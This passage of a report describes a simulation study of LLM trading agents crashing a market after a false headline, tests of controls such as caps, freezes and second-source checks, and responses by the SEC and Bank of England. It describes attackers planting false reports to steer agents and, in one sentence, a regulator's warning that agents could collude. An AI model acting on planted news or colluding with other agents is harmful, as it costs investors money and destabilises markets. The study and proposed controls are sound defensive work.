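Wang and Saxena also tested a market five times as deep, in which 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. They point out that 1,500 is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those agents would hold $45 million, which is 18% of the money in all such accounts. It seems very unlikely that so much would be invested in one company's shares, let alone controlled by agents that all sell within four minutes. A very small company is a more plausible target. If the same proportions held in a market one-tenth as deep as the original, $1.2 million might be enough to cause a crash, which is what about 700 average accounts hold.

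The assumed timing also makes crashes more likely. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did in 97%. Many real agents check the news once a day or wait for their owner's approval, which would spread their orders out much further. Dividing each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents, but none with 400.

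The value traders in the simulation, however, always knew that the share was worth $100. Real investors would see the same headline and might wait for the company to deny it before buying, so a real price could fall further with the same number of agents. The simulation is useful for understanding how a crash could happen, but not for estimating how likely one is today.

Using stored probabilities instead of live decisions made little difference to the result. The researchers also had Luna make each agent's decisions live in the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that other agents' sales had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs under both methods.

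### Capping trades on unconfirmed news

A position limit restricts how much an agent can hold or trade. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce it, so that the limit still holds when a persuasive story changes the model's decisions.

In Wang and Saxena's attack study, each piece of false good news led the agent to spend about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could trade. If the price then fell by 5%, the agent would lose $800. A rule capping purchases based on unconfirmed reports at 10% of the account would limit the purchase to $2,000 and the loss to $100.

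When the report is true, the cap reduces the agent's profit by as much as it would have reduced its loss from a false one. If the price rises by 5%, the agent makes $100 instead of $800. If the agent is usually right about the news, its owner would therefore give up some average profit to avoid a large loss.

The agent can recover part of the missed profit by buying in two stages. It spends $2,000 at once and the other $14,000 only if a check confirms the report. Suppose half of the 5% gain is left by then:

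$2,000 × 5% + $14,000 × 2.5% = $450

Compared with buying everything immediately, this costs $350 if the report is true and saves $700 if it is false, assuming the check is always right. Buying everything at once is better only if the agent has good reason to be more than 67% confident that the report is true.

The cap has to cover all of an agent's unconfirmed trades together, or an attacker could publish eight false reports and persuade the agent to spend $2,000 on each. The cap should also cover sales, since a shareholder can lose money by selling on false bad news. Wang and Saxena didn't test a cap of this kind in their simulated market. But by the same rough calculation, if each of the 400 agents had sold only 10% of its shares, the fall would have been about $0.58 instead of $5.83. So a cap that protects one customer could also protect the market if enough agents had one.

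### Halting an agent without making it sell

For one investor in a calm market, a stop-loss order can prevent a small loss from becoming a large one. But if many investors set their orders to sell at similar prices, each sale can trigger the next. For example, a false report might push a share's price down to $97, where one group's stop-loss orders take effect. Those sales might push the price to $96, which triggers another group's orders. Stop-loss orders also don't guarantee the chosen price, so an investor who expected to sell at $97 might get $90.

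When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. This is an extreme test, because real investors set their stop-losses at many different levels. The main simulation also left out the exchange's trading pause, which should work much better against such a sudden fall than it did against the agents' slower selling.

The researchers therefore recommend stopping the agent and leaving its shares alone. They tested three controls, separately and together. The first froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The second set a limit of 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. The third required a second source to confirm a headline before an agent could act on it. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

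| Controls | False headline | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking for a second source worked perfectly against the false headline because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. It didn't help with the other two shocks, which involved no news. The loss limit worked well when prices fell first, but 6% of the false-headline runs that used it still ended in a crash because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

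The freeze helped in all three cases because it reacted to the price without waiting for a model's response. It was also much more sensitive than the exchange's 5% limit. In such a calm simulated market, a fall of roughly 0.2% within a minute would have triggered it. There is some evidence from real markets that a short halt can work. During the 2010 crash, prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in an important futures contract.

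The freeze sometimes stops the agents for no good reason. In an hour without a shock, it started an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, which traded more. At ten minutes each, 2.4 freezes would keep the Gemini agents from placing new orders for about 24 minutes. A less sensitive setting reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still prevented most of the damage.

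A halt could also trap an investor in a share whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents oversold, pushing the price at least 9.6% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the freeze and limits, the price settled close to its new value. But all the bad news in this test arrived at once. If a real scandal kept getting worse for a week, an agent that had stopped trading would keep losing money on shares it already owned. Only a prior limit on how much it could hold would restrict that loss.

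### What human approval adds

A person who has to approve an order can call the company, look for a denial or wait. People also answer at different times, so approval would spread out the sales that caused the simulated crashes. Wang and Saxena didn't simulate human approval, though, and it will do little good if the person approves the order after reading only the agent's confident summary.

Approval also becomes less practical as agents trade more often. In her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability called relying on a person for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic". An owner could instead require approval only for orders that are unusually large or based on unconfirmed news. In the earlier example, the agent could spend the first $2,000 alone and ask before spending the other $14,000. For large or urgent orders,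 Wang and Saxena suggest requiring two separate signals, much as some financial firms require two people to authorise a payment.

### What regulators have done

Rules written for older trading programs already require some of these controls. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to be able to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

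Wang and Saxena describe what happened when such controls failed at the American firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, the firm's faulty software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million market orders within 45 minutes. Knight Capital lost over $460 million, and the SEC brought its first case under Rule 15c3-5. But a credit check would not stop a customer from selling $16,000 worth of shares after a false report, because the order is well within the customer's means.

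On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC about AI agents in brokerage accounts and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. They also asked about herding, and whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information or social media rumours. The blogger behind elmerdata.ai, a personal blog, expected the SEC to stay silent, partly because such a letter is a request, not a subpoena.

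The Bank of England has studied the problem more publicly. In April, it told Parliament that it was testing AI agents for herding and rejected a committee's criticism that its approach was to "wait and see", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations in which language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed this work as ongoing in June. The project's aims include finding out what makes agents act alike and testing ways to change their behaviour.

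Breeden warned in her June speech that agents responding to the same triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis. She raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models, but did not announce one. Wang and Saxena summarise the Bank's position as a warning that agents could trigger a "market meltdown", which sounds more definite than her speech. Breeden also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. According to TicinoNews' *«L'IA potrebbe manipolare (anche) i mercati finanziari»* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier said in October that investment funds generally left trading decisions to people, though he thought the dangers were underestimated.

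The speech may still mark a change of policy. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read it as a sign that the Bank now saw a need for rules specific to AI, after years of insisting that existing rules were enough. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that in November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity.

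Later that month, the committee concluded that the most important parts of the financial system still made limited use of autonomous agents, and it called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of the firms that completed the full survey and could act within set restrictions at 46%, but only 2% had given an agent broad autonomy. These figures cover every kind of work, so the share of firms that let an agent trade freely is probably below 2%. They leave out customers who connect their own agents to a brokerage account. The committee also said it was still unclear who should compensate people when an agent's transaction goes wrong.
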